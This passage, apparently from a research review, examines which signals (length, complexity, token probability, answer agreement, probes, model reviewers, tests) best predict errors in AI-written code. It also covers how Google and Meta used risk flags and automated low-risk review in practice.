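So far, every failure has counted as equally harmful. Suppose the 10-line output decides whether a user may delete an account, and the 200-line output lays out a monthly report. If a mistake in the deletion code would do 50 times as much harm as one in the report code, and we count the harm from a report mistake as 1, the expected harm is 0.10 × 50 = 5 for the deletion code and 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 for the report code. The team should read the deletion code first, even though the report code is five times as likely to be wrong.

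Fault studies offer little help in judging how much harm a fault could do. Ni and colleagues note that none of their four datasets records how serious each fault was or how important each module is. They also found no agreed way to include severity when evaluating a predictor. Length and complexity can't stand in for severity or importance, because a permissions check may be a single short condition and a fault in it could still be serious. The people who run the program usually know which parts handle payments, personal data or deletion, so they can sort outputs into a few rough levels of potential harm without any prediction.

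Another assumption in the example was that reviewers notice every mistake in what they read. If a reviewer instead notices half of the mistakes in the 200-line output but 90% of those in the 100-line one, they will find 0.25 failures on average by reading the longer output and 0.32 by reading the shorter one. The 100-line output is then the better choice even for a reviewer who can open only one.

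Putting these together, a sensible priority for each output is

(chance of failure × harm × chance of noticing) / (lines + cost of opening)

A complexity metric can help to estimate the chance of failure. It may also help to estimate reading time, if intricate code takes longer to read per line. In that case, a high complexity score would raise both the chance of failure on the top of the fraction and the reading time on the bottom, so it could either raise or lower the output's priority.

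### What carries over to AI-written code

The calculation uses budgets, base rates and harm in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. All the tests of size-only orders above used code from human projects, so the measured values may differ for AI-written code.

Some evidence suggests that failures also rise more slowly than length in AI-written code. In the *Kozuchi Agent* results, the largest patches failed about three times as often as the smallest but were at least 25 times as long, so small patches had far more failures per changed line. If review time depended only on the number of changed lines, this would favour reviewing the smallest patches first. But even a two-line patch usually requires the reviewer to read the surrounding code, because the mistake may lie in how the patch affects that code. Reading that code could easily take longer than reading the patch itself,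 which favours larger patches.

**Change history.** The trained models for code changes used up to 14 metrics. Three describe the history of the files, such as how many developers had modified them, and three describe the experience of the person making the change. A newly generated function has no history, so a team couldn't use the history metrics for it. When an agent edits an existing file, the file's history is still available. AI models have no direct equivalent of developer experience, though a model's past success on similar tasks might be a substitute.

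Training a predictor also takes time. To imitate real use, Yang and colleagues and their critics trained each predictor on two months of changes and tested it on changes made after a further two-month gap. By the time a team has reviewed enough of one AI model's outputs to train a predictor, it may have switched to another model, and the old pattern may not hold. For example, a predictor trained on GPT-3.5, whose failed answers tended to be the simpler ones, could rank GPT-4o's answers in the wrong order.

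Reviewers can often have AI-written code tested before they look at it, which changes what is left to review. Suppose tests remove 80 of the 100 wrong outputs in the base-rate example and none of the correct ones. Of the remaining 920 outputs, 20 are wrong, or about 2%. If the tool still flags 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, it gives 12 correct warnings and 180 false ones. It may also do worse, because the mistakes that get past the tests may have little relation to length. A link between length and failed tests therefore doesn't show that length predicts the mistakes left for a human to find.

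A team can inspect or test a human-written module that looks risky, or pay someone to rewrite it. With AI-written code, the team can also discard the module and generate a new version, so a false alarm may use some computing time instead of a reviewer's attention. This makes a tool with many false alarms more acceptable.

How much regeneration helps depends on why the output was likely to fail. Suppose the team has reliable tests for the 200-line output with a 50% chance of failure. If each attempt fails independently half the time, the chance that two attempts both fail is 25%. If instead half of such tasks are beyond the model, the chance that every attempt fails stays at 50%, however many it makes. Campos and colleagues' predictor could rank answers well from the problem alone, which suggests that the second case is often closer to the truth. Without tests, regeneration is less useful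 because the team can't easily tell whether the new answer is better.

Regeneration also makes size easier to manipulate. Fault studies treated the length of a module as given, but a model can split a 200-line function into ten short ones on request. Each piece would move towards the front of a smallest-first order and the back of a largest-first one, even if the code did the same thing and contained the same mistakes. A team that ranks by size should therefore measure all the code written for a task together, or at least use the same unit for every output.

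## Whether other warning signs do better than length

To predict which AI-written code is wrong, a team can use signals other than length and complexity. It can check the probability the model assigned to each token, compare several answers to the same task, train a predictor on the model's internal state, have a second model review the code, or run tests. All of these take more work than counting lines, so each is worth using only if it predicts failure better than length does. It also matters whether a signal can separate good and bad answers to the same task or only hard tasks from easy ones.

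### Token probability and length

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 50-token answer has a total probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, and a 300-token answer has one of 0.05. A reviewer who starts with the least probable answers will therefore read mostly long ones.

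Taking the average probability per token removes this penalty for length but creates another problem. The table shows what happens if one token has a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.99:

| | 50 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total, no doubtful token | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Total, one doubtful token | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Average, no doubtful token | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Average, one doubtful token | 0.976 | 0.988 |
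| Lowest, one doubtful token | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A single wrong token, such as `<` instead of `<=`, can make a program incorrect. But one low-confidence token barely changes the average confidence of a 300-token answer if the other 299 have high confidence.

The lowest token probability in an answer avoids dilution, but it also depends on length. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being doubtful, a 50-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one doubtful token, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance.

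*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tests a compromise. It uses entropy, which is high where the model finds several next tokens plausible, and averages only the five highest values in each program. These are the AUCs for programs by Qwen3-14B, an open model, with the time each method took per HumanEval problem:

| | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | HumanEval | MBPP | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
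| Average entropy | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.526 | not reported |
| Five highest entropies | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.570 | 2.3 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 0.776 | 0.748 | 0.741 | 0.648 | 7.1 |
| Tests written by the model | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.822 | 0.730 | 3.1 |

Using the five highest values helped a lot on APPS, a set of competitive-programming problems, and much less on the short functions of HumanEval and MBPP. The paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes the few tokens that decide whether a program works. Length could also explain part of the gain, because the five highest values tend to be higher in a long program than in a short one. APPS programs probably vary more in length, and the harder problems probably need longer programs.

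Entropy in comments was misleading. Using only comment tokens gave an AUC of 0.375, so programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct.

### Calibration

A reviewer can rank answers by risk as long as the scores are in the right order. But to weigh risk against the harm a failure would cause and the time needed to read the code, the reviewer needs the probability of failure, so the scores have to be calibrated. With calibrated scores, for example, about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of passing do pass.

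In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), Spiess, Gros and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now old models, and found that their raw probabilities were badly calibrated. When GPT-3.5 completed a line of code with an average token probability above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time.

They measured the quality of each score by its squared error, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They then compared it with the error from always stating the overall pass rate r, which is r(1 − r):

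skill = 1 − squared error / (r(1 − r))

A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than always predicting the overall pass rate, and 1 is perfect. Germany's weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. GPT-3.5's raw total probability had a skill score of −1.70 on HumanEval, because the total for a whole function is often close to zero, while 65% of the functions passed.

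Spiess and colleagues then rescaled the scores with a logistic regression fitted to answers whose outcomes they knew. They did the same for length alone, which few other studies of these signals have done. Each cell gives the skill for GPT-3.5 and then for Codex:

| | Line completion | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Average probability | 0.08 / 0.09 | −0.02 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
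| Model's answer to "is this correct?" | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.00 |
| Length | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.03 / −0.03 | 0.01 / −0.01 |

For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, total probability did better than the pass rate, while length and average probability had essentially no skill. Length therefore can't explain the total's advantage. The total may do better because it reflects how many doubtful tokens an answer contains. However, HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and the total had no such advantage for Codex.

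This comparison favored the other signals, because single lines and short functions don't vary much in length. Spiess and colleagues also had only one answer per task, so the scores may have reflected the difficulty of the task rather than the quality of the answer.

Token probabilities take almost no extra work to get if the provider supplies them, but many providers of closed models don't. Rescaling them also requires known outcomes, and it could take more than 64 of these before rescaling helped. When Spiess and colleagues fitted the rescaling formula to either HumanEval or MBPP and used it on the other, it worked almost as well. But when they fitted it to line completion and used it for whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

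The best result for line completion came from showing GPT-3.5 five earlier completions similar to the new one, along with whether each had passed, and asking whether the new one was correct. After rescaling, this method had a skill of 0.15. Five random examples gave no skill, so a team would need a large store of past results to find similar ones.

### How length distorts the evaluation of uncertainty scores

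A useless score can look good if both the score and the method of marking answers depend on length. Suppose a benchmark marks every answer over 20 words as wrong. Length then predicts the marks perfectly, with an AUC of 1, and any score that rises with length also appears to work.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found a less extreme version of this in question answering. The study tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of marking answers. Length alone competed well with proper uncertainty scores when answers were marked by how many words they shared with a reference answer, a method that favoured short answers. Length came last when another language model marked the answers. That model's marking agreed better with human judgments of 450 answers.

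They also proved that random marking errors add noise to the AUC and pull it towards 0.5 but don't favour any score. Errors that correlate with a score favour or penalise it, however large the benchmark is.

Code benchmarks mostly avoid this bias because tests don't fail a program for being long. They may have a milder bias in the opposite direction. Five tests can cover most of a short function but only some of the branches in a long one, so a larger share of the mistakes in long code may go undetected, which would make length look like a weaker predictor than it is.

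Even when answers are marked reliably, length can predict errors well enough to rival other warning signs. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the length of a model's output predicted whether its answers to a set of mathematics problems were correct, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 depending on the model. The AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when the researchers fitted the predictor on one benchmark and used it on another. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four benchmarks, the median incorrect reasoning trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one.

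These results concern the length of the text a model writes while working out an answer, not the length of the finished code. Training may explain part of the link between longer reasoning and wrong answers. Kadam cites a finding that GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. But a team using a reasoning model could easily record the length of the model's reasoning and use it as another simple baseline for evaluating other signals.

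### Disagreement among repeated answers

If two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. This assumes that the task allows only one correct output. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measure called incoherence, the chance that two programs sampled from a model disagree on a random input. If E is the chance that one sampled program gives the wrong output, the chance that at least one of two is wrong is at most E + E, so

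incoherence ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, for example, the model's error rate on that task must be at least 10%.

In one study, researchers had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs' outputs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made any errors. When the programs all agreed, the average error rate was 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks.

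The paper's finding of no false positives applies to tasks, not to individual programs. If nine of ten programs are correct and one is wrong, the task is flagged, but the program a reviewer reads is probably correct. Every program written for a task has the same incoherence, so it can't help a reviewer choose between them. Incoherence is best understood as a measure of how hard the task is for that model.

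The main cost is writing more programs. These are the results for GPT-4o on the 426 MBPP tasks:

| Programs per task | Share of tasks with errors detected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Generating ten programs cost about two cents per task, which is cheap compared with a reviewer's time. But the tasks were short, and having an agent repeat a long change to a large project would cost far more.

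To judge a particular answer, a team can measure how many of the other answers agree with it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, did this without running the code. They sampled ten extra answers per task and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether each would always produce the same output as the original. The table compares this with other signals for the same answers. Each range covers five models from OpenAI and Google:

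| AUC | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Agreement with ten other answers | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked if its answer is correct | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

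Agreement was the best of these signals for every model on Python, and five extra answers worked almost as well as ten. But the study did not compare agreement with length or hold the task fixed.

Every signal was weaker on Java than on Python. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's repetitive structure makes sampled answers too similar. The choice of tasks could also explain the gap. The Java tasks were translations of MBPP's basic problems, while the Python tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a signal that mostly detects hard tasks will do better where difficulty varies more. *Code Is More Than Text* supports this second explanation, because token entropy was much weaker there on MBPP than on APPS, and both benchmarks were in Python.

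Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, ran 100 answers per task on up to 20 inputs and scored how far the answers' behaviour split into separate groups. On HumanEval, the score had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.92, depending on the model, for separating tasks the model solved at least once from those it never solved. Variation in answer length did worse for all eight models, with AUCs of 0.42 to 0.83. This does not show that the score beats length itself, since a model could write 100 long answers of the same length, which would show no variation.

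Ren and colleagues also report a correlation of up to −0.99 between their score and the pass rate on HumanEval. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a high pass rate forces disagreement to be low. If 90% of the answers to a task are correct, two answers picked at random will both be correct, and so agree, about 81% of the time.

Writing and comparing 100 answers took 55 seconds per task, nearly all of it on writing. Using 25 answers took 22 seconds and lowered the AUC only from 0.782 to 0.765, but using five lowered the AUC to 0.635.

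Disagreement among answers doesn't reveal a mistake that they all share. In Ren and colleagues' example, DeepSeek-Coder misread the even-digits task just as GPT-4o did in Sepidband and colleagues' study, returning even numbers such as 10 and 12. Its answers had a disagreement score of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet none of them passed. Because both models made the same mistake, comparing their answers might not have revealed it either.

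### Probes on internal states

As a model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small predictor trained on these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the code is correct. The weights are learned from earlier answers whose test results are known.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* applied a probe to Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Even after the researchers removed the part of the signal that prompt length could linearly explain, the probe did much better than predictors that used only prompt length, including more flexible ones.

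This rules out prompt length as the explanation, but not task difficulty. A team could use such a probe to decide which tasks need more careful review or which to give to a stronger model, but not to choose between two answers, because the model hasn't written either yet.

Probes that read the finished code can do more. Campos and colleagues' probe did better than chance among answers to the same problem, but much less well than it did overall. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) examines a method that contrasts hidden states for correct and incorrect programs written for the same task. This stops the probe from relying on which tasks are hard, but the two programs may still differ in length.

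Complicated probes don't seem necessary. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), simple methods did about as well as more complex ones for probes that used the hidden state at a single token. Much of the useful information was near the end of the answer, and the wording of the prompt affected how well the probes worked.

A probe adds very little computing time, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for closed models. Each new model also needs a new probe and a new set of answers whose results are known. A probe may also miss a misunderstood task if the model's hidden state is the same as it would be for a correct solution.

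### Language-model reviewers

A second model can read the code and the task description together, so it could notice a misunderstanding that no measurement of the code alone would reveal. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, a test in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, one correct and one with a bug. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they also rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

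Length and task difficulty can't explain much of this result. Both designs in a pair are for the same task and are probably similar in length, so a reviewer who flagged long designs would do little better than chance. This is stronger evidence than a high AUC across unrelated tasks, though the result may not hold for ordinary software.

The variation in false alarms greatly affects how useful a reviewing model's warnings are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the model catches 96.5% of them. If it rejects 2% of the correct outputs, 84% of its warnings are right. If it rejects 59% of the correct outputs, only 15% of its warnings are right, and the team has to check 531 correct outputs. A team should therefore measure a reviewing model's false alarms on its own code before relying on it.

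Some false alarms occur because the reviewing model is too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites an earlier study in which a model flagged code for lacking error handling it didn't need. Models can also be too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that model reviewers gave too much weight to good names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little to faults that appear only when the code runs. AI-written code often has all of these surface qualities even when it is wrong.

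Kadam's review cites evidence that length also biases the scores of language-model judges, and that reward models, which score answers during training, gave higher scores largely for longer responses. It recommends checking judges against human ratings and controlling for length and presentation. A judge that preferred long answers would be especially unreliable for a model like GPT-4o, whose failed answers on short benchmarks tended to be longer than its correct ones. The judge would rate those failed answers too highly, so the reviewer would get to them too late.

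### Tests

A failed test is usually better evidence than any of these signals, because it shows that the code produced an output somebody considered wrong. Existing tests also take little effort to run. But a new function often has no tests of its own, and the project's other tests may not run it.

The model can write the tests itself. In *Code Is More Than Text*, each model wrote ten tests for a task, and the score was the share its program passed. Running these tests took less than half as long as comparing repeated answers. This score was the best single signal for Qwen3-14B on HumanEval and MBPP, but not on APPS.

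The tests also contributed most when the researchers combined signals. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, combining the tests with token entropy and agreement between ten plain-English plans gave an AUC of 0.748. Removing the tests lowered the AUC to 0.617, while removing the plans lowered it to 0.739 and removing token entropy lowered it to 0.746. A team that already runs such tests may therefore gain little from token probabilities on tasks like these.

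Tests written by a model can be wrong in the same way as its code. If a model treats "even digits" as even numbers, it may well write a test that requires 10 and 12 in the output, and its incorrect function will pass. The example in the task description doesn't expose the error either, because the even numbers from 2 to 8 are the same as the even digits.

Kadam cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the tests that Reflexion generated on MBPP, where a false positive is incorrect code that passes. Tests can also fail correct code if the model gets the expected output wrong. A person could reduce both problems by checking the expected outputs, which is often quicker than reading the code.

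Tests written by people are less likely to contain the same misunderstanding as the model's code, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of. None of the AUCs above measures how many mistakes such tests miss, because the studies counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests. Finding the missed mistakes would take additional tests or careful human review of programs that passed.

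### Which comparisons include length

Few of these studies compare their signals with length, and those that do often measure the length of something other than the code:

| Study | Length-only baseline in the main results |
|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | Length of the generated code |
| Santilli and colleagues | Length of the answer, but for questions rather than code |
| *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* | Length of the prompt |
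| Ren and colleagues | Only the variation in length among repeated answers |
| Valentin and colleagues | None |
| Bouchard and colleagues | None |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | None |

The researchers could add length as a baseline without new experiments, since they already have the programs and their test results. The comparison would matter most for LiveCodeBench and APPS, whose harder problems call for longer programs. Agreement between repeated answers had an AUC of up to 0.87 on LiveCodeBench, but without a figure for length on the same programs, it is unclear how close a line count would come.

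## What happened when risk flags were used in code review

Researchers tested most of the predictors described so far on old code, so no developer had to respond to a warning. Google and Meta have shown warnings to their own engineers during code review. Google found no change in how its developers worked. Meta's engineers did respond, but the warnings came with an extra reviewer or a block on releasing the change, and Meta's randomised trial did not measure whether this prevented incidents.

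### Google's warnings about files

By December 2011, Google was marking some files as "hot spots" in its code review system. According to *What's the problem?* (2011), a copy of Google's announcement, these were the 10% of files that had recently needed the most bug fixes. A file lost the mark if it went for a while without many fixes. A warning appeared whenever a reviewer opened a marked file. Google hoped the reviewer would then spend more time on the code or pass it to someone more experienced.

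Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, reported that the warnings led to "no identifiable change in developer behavior". Poor predictions may not have been the main reason. The tool's author, quoted in Boyter (2015), said that an earlier algorithm, on which Google's was based, had done well at finding bad code when developers reviewed its results, but thought such predictions would be more useful for automated jobs, such as deciding which tests to run first.

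The warnings applied to files rather than changes, which was one of their weaknesses. A reviewer checking a corrected comment in a hot-spot file got the same warning as one checking a rewritten algorithm. Developers also couldn't remove the warning by improving their changes.

### How Meta scores changes

Meta scores each code change for the risk that it will cause a serious incident, such as an outage. The company used to freeze parts of its code during holidays and other busy periods, and it wanted to let safe changes through. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes the early versions of the score. Its data on which changes caused incidents are unusually reliable because Meta's engineers investigate each incident and record the change that triggered it, while most researchers have to guess this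 from later bug fixes. But the data leave out faults that did not cause an incident.

Before the score existed, experts listed the parts of the code they considered risky. On past data, their lists would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of the incidents. A regression based on the files' properties would have caught 56% of incidents by holding back the same share of changes, and one that also used properties of the change would have caught 61%.

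Cyclomatic complexity contributed almost nothing to either regression. Mockus and colleagues left it out of the file model because its rank correlation with lines of code was 0.96. They included it in the change model as the highest complexity of any modified file. The table shows z values for some of that model's predictors. A z value is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and values above about 2 are statistically significant.

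| Predictor of an incident | z value |
|---|---|
| A modified file was involved in an earlier incident | 17.1 |
| The change affects a critical service | 9.4 |
| Churn | 8.5 |
| Number of files modified | 5.2 |
| Highest test coverage of a modified file | 4.8 |
| Number of reviewers | 2.9 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity of a modified file | 0.5 |

Churn measures size, although Mockus and colleagues define it in one place as the total length of the modified files and in another as the number of lines changed. With size and the other predictors held fixed, complexity had no detectable link with incidents. This agrees with the studies of faults in classes, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of single functions.

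A version that Meta later described as its production model does include complexity, totalled over all the files a change touches. None of the model's predictors listed in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) directly measures the length of those files, so the complexity total may be serving as a measure of size.

The table also shows that changes with more reviewers and better-tested files were more likely to cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues attribute this to engineers already recognising many risky changes and checking them more thoroughly. These predictors are useful for finding risky changes, but engineers could read a warning based on them as advice to review and test less. Meta therefore chose predictors whose warnings would make sensible advice. It could do this without making the predictions worse because many of the candidate predictors were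 highly correlated. Because of these correlations, an engineer can't assume that the factors listed in a warning are what makes the change risky.

### Thresholds and the share of incidents caught

Abreu and colleagues replaced the regression with a language model of 13 billion parameters. It reads the title of a change, the author's test plan and the code itself. They trained it on past changes labelled 0 or 1, depending on whether the change had caused an incident, and used the probability it gave to "1" as the risk score. They then tested both methods on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents:

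| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% (moderate risk to users) | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% (high risk to users, such as Black Friday) | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same percentage of the changes that cause incidents. The language model caught many more, but incidents are so rare that only about 1 in 140 of the changes it flagged at the 10% threshold had caused one.

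Neither Abreu and colleagues nor Mockus and colleagues report how many incidents they would have caught by holding back the largest changes. Both set their thresholds by the number of changes, not lines, so reviewing 10% of changes could mean reading more than 10% of the code.

Amazon's Prime Video has tested a model that uses only the change itself, partly because its services change so quickly that their history becomes out of date. This approach could suit AI-written code, which often has no history. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that 93% of the model's flags were right on data from 2024 and that it caught 79% of risky changes. These figures are far better than Meta's but not directly comparable. About 5% of Prime Video's changes had caused incidents, roughly 30 times Meta's rate, which by itself would make a larger share of flags right. The results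 also come from past data, not from using the model in practice.

### What happened to the changes Meta held back

An engineer whose change scores above Meta's threshold during a freeze can rework it, wait until the freeze ends, or ask for an exception. During the winter holidays of 2023, the regression held back 16% of changes. Engineers released more than a third of these anyway after giving a reason. Mockus and colleagues do not report how often those changes caused incidents, so it is unclear whether engineers could recognise false alarms.

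Compared with the previous winter, Meta released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer incidents, or about a third as many incidents per change. Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective". But the comparison has no control group, and Meta's code, testing and staff could all have changed in a year. It is better evidence that Meta could relax its freezes without an obvious increase in incidents than that the model reduced incidents. Meta (2025) also reports that in 2024 it released over 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact" during an event that would previously have required a freeze.

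### A randomised trial of extra review

The best evidence on how people respond to risk flags comes from a five-week trial at Meta. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes with risk scores in the top 5% and randomly assigned about half to extra review and the rest to normal review. For changes given extra review, the system added a recommended reviewer. If the author tried to release the change without that reviewer's approval or another accepted safeguard, a message prompted them to give a reason.

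| Outcome | Relative difference with extra review |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final score was below the threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9.0% |
| All comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of the change | +4.9% |
| Reviewers' active time | +1.0% |
| Time from first publication to release | +0.5% |

All these differences are statistically significant, but they are relative, and Paraspatki and colleagues do not publish the baseline rates. If 20% of changes normally ended below the threshold, for example, extra review would have raised that to about 22%.

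People at Meta clearly changed their behavior, unlike those at Google. But Google only showed a warning, whereas Meta also assigned a reviewer and interrupted the author. Meta's trial tested these steps together, so we can't tell from it how much a flag alone would achieve.

The trial also didn't measure incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that more comments and a lower final score may not mean fewer incidents, since the score is only a model's prediction. At the rate implied by Abreu and colleagues' results, each half of the trial would have contained only about 70 changes that caused incidents, so even if it had measured incidents, it could reliably have detected only a drop of around 40% or more.

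In a second trial, with 5,372 changes, Paraspatki and colleagues tested a better way of choosing the extra reviewer. The recommended reviewers commented 10% more and approved 8% more changes, but the total number of comments and the final risk scores did not change significantly.

### Showing reviewers where to look

A warning about a large change doesn't show the reviewer which part to read. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to solve this at Meta by highlighting the parts of a change that most influenced a language model's risk score. They estimated each part's influence from attention weights, numbers inside the model that determine how much it draws on each token.

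The test used changes that had caused outages, in which experts had marked the responsible lines. The two highest-ranked blocks of code included at least one of those lines in 54% of the changes. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 26 changes, so the true figure could be well above or below 54%.

Length may also explain part of this result. A longer block is more likely to contain a responsible line, and the way the method adds up scores within a block tends to favour longer blocks. Liu and colleagues do not compare the method with simply highlighting the two longest blocks.

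When Liu and colleagues added the highlights to Meta's review tool, they received 7 positive responses and 48 negative ones. Engineers complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. They also pointed out that a highlight could mark code that had lowered the model's risk estimate for the change. Annoyed engineers may be more likely to send feedback, so these numbers don't show what most engineers thought. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the highlights helped reviewers find mistakes.

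### Using low scores to skip review

Meta now also uses the risk score to decide which changes no human needs to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the amount of code had outgrown the time available to review it. In a year, the average size of a human's change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, which shows that reviews became slower but not whether reviewers read large changes less carefully.

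The system, called RADAR, combines the risk score with fixed rules and a language-model reviewer. Many of the changes it assesses come from RACER, an AI agent that does routine jobs such as removing unused code. For RACER jobs with a good safety record, a change can qualify if its score is in the safest 50%. The limit is usually the safest 20% for other AI-written changes and the safest 5% for human-written ones. RACER has a higher limit because its jobs are narrow, not because AI-written code was found to be safer.

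RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and released 332,000 of them. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Most of this difference could come from how Meta selected the changes. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safest half of changes caused 11.5% of incidents and the riskiest half caused 88.5%, so selecting by score alone would give about an eightfold difference in incident rates. RADAR also selects simple kinds of change, which would increase the difference.

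Adams and colleagues say that safety did not decline when they relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they do not give separate incident rates for the two periods. Experts also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. This evidence is relevant but depends on judgments made after the fact. A better test would be to send a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers and count the mistakes they find.

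With RADAR, the absence of a flag can mean nobody reads the code. Flags could also make people review unflagged code less carefully, if they take the missing flag as a sign of approval. Meta's randomised trial can't show whether this happens, because it included only high-risk changes. To find out, researchers could show flags to some teams and not others, then compare how long the teams spend reviewing unflagged changes and how many mistakes they miss.

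### Pull requests written by AI agents

Meta's results come from one company with detailed incident records. Open-source projects seldom have such records, so a predictor for agent-written pull requests may have to predict whether people will merge them or how much discussion they will need. Researchers can study these outcomes in AIDev, a public dataset of such pull requests, but neither outcome measures correctness.

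A maintainer may reject correct code because the project doesn't want the feature, or merge incorrect code without reading it. Most of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded review, so merging is especially weak evidence that code works. Review effort is also hard to interpret, because a 1,000-line pull request takes longer to read than a 10-line one even if both are correct. Size would therefore predict effort even if it had nothing to do with mistakes. Predicting effort could still help a team plan its time.

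Complexity thresholds developed for human code may not need much adjustment for AI-written code of the same length. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" to find 42,792 functions and other pieces of code that AI had probably written. They compared these with older human code from the same projects, matched to within 20% in length where possible. The differences across more than 50 code metrics were small, and much smaller than those in earlier laboratory studies.

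The matching removes most differences in length, so the study doesn't contradict Improta and colleagues' finding that older models wrote much shorter functions than humans. The sample also includes only code that developers chose to keep and label as AI-written. Similar complexity scores don't show that AI-written and human-written code are equally likely to be wrong.

### Changing code to get below a threshold

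Code authors have a reason to lower a risk score once it has consequences. Liu and colleagues show a warning that advises the author to write a fuller test plan, add a second reviewer and make smaller changes, because the current change has more lines than 80% of changes. An author could follow the advice about size by submitting the same code in several parts, though each part might then be easier to review.

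In Meta's trial, more changes scored below the threshold when a high score meant extra review. Paraspatki and colleagues say that developers often reworked their code to avoid needing the additional reviewer. Some probably made it safer, but others may only have lowered its risk score. The increase in abandoned changes is also ambiguous, because a developer might abandon a large change and resubmit it in pieces. Paraspatki and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

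Cyclomatic complexity is just as easy to lower. A programmer or an AI model could split a function with 20 decisions, which has a complexity of 21, into four functions with five decisions each and a fifth that calls them in order. The highest complexity of any function would fall to 6, below McCabe's limit of 10, but the program would make the same decisions and its total complexity would rise to 25.

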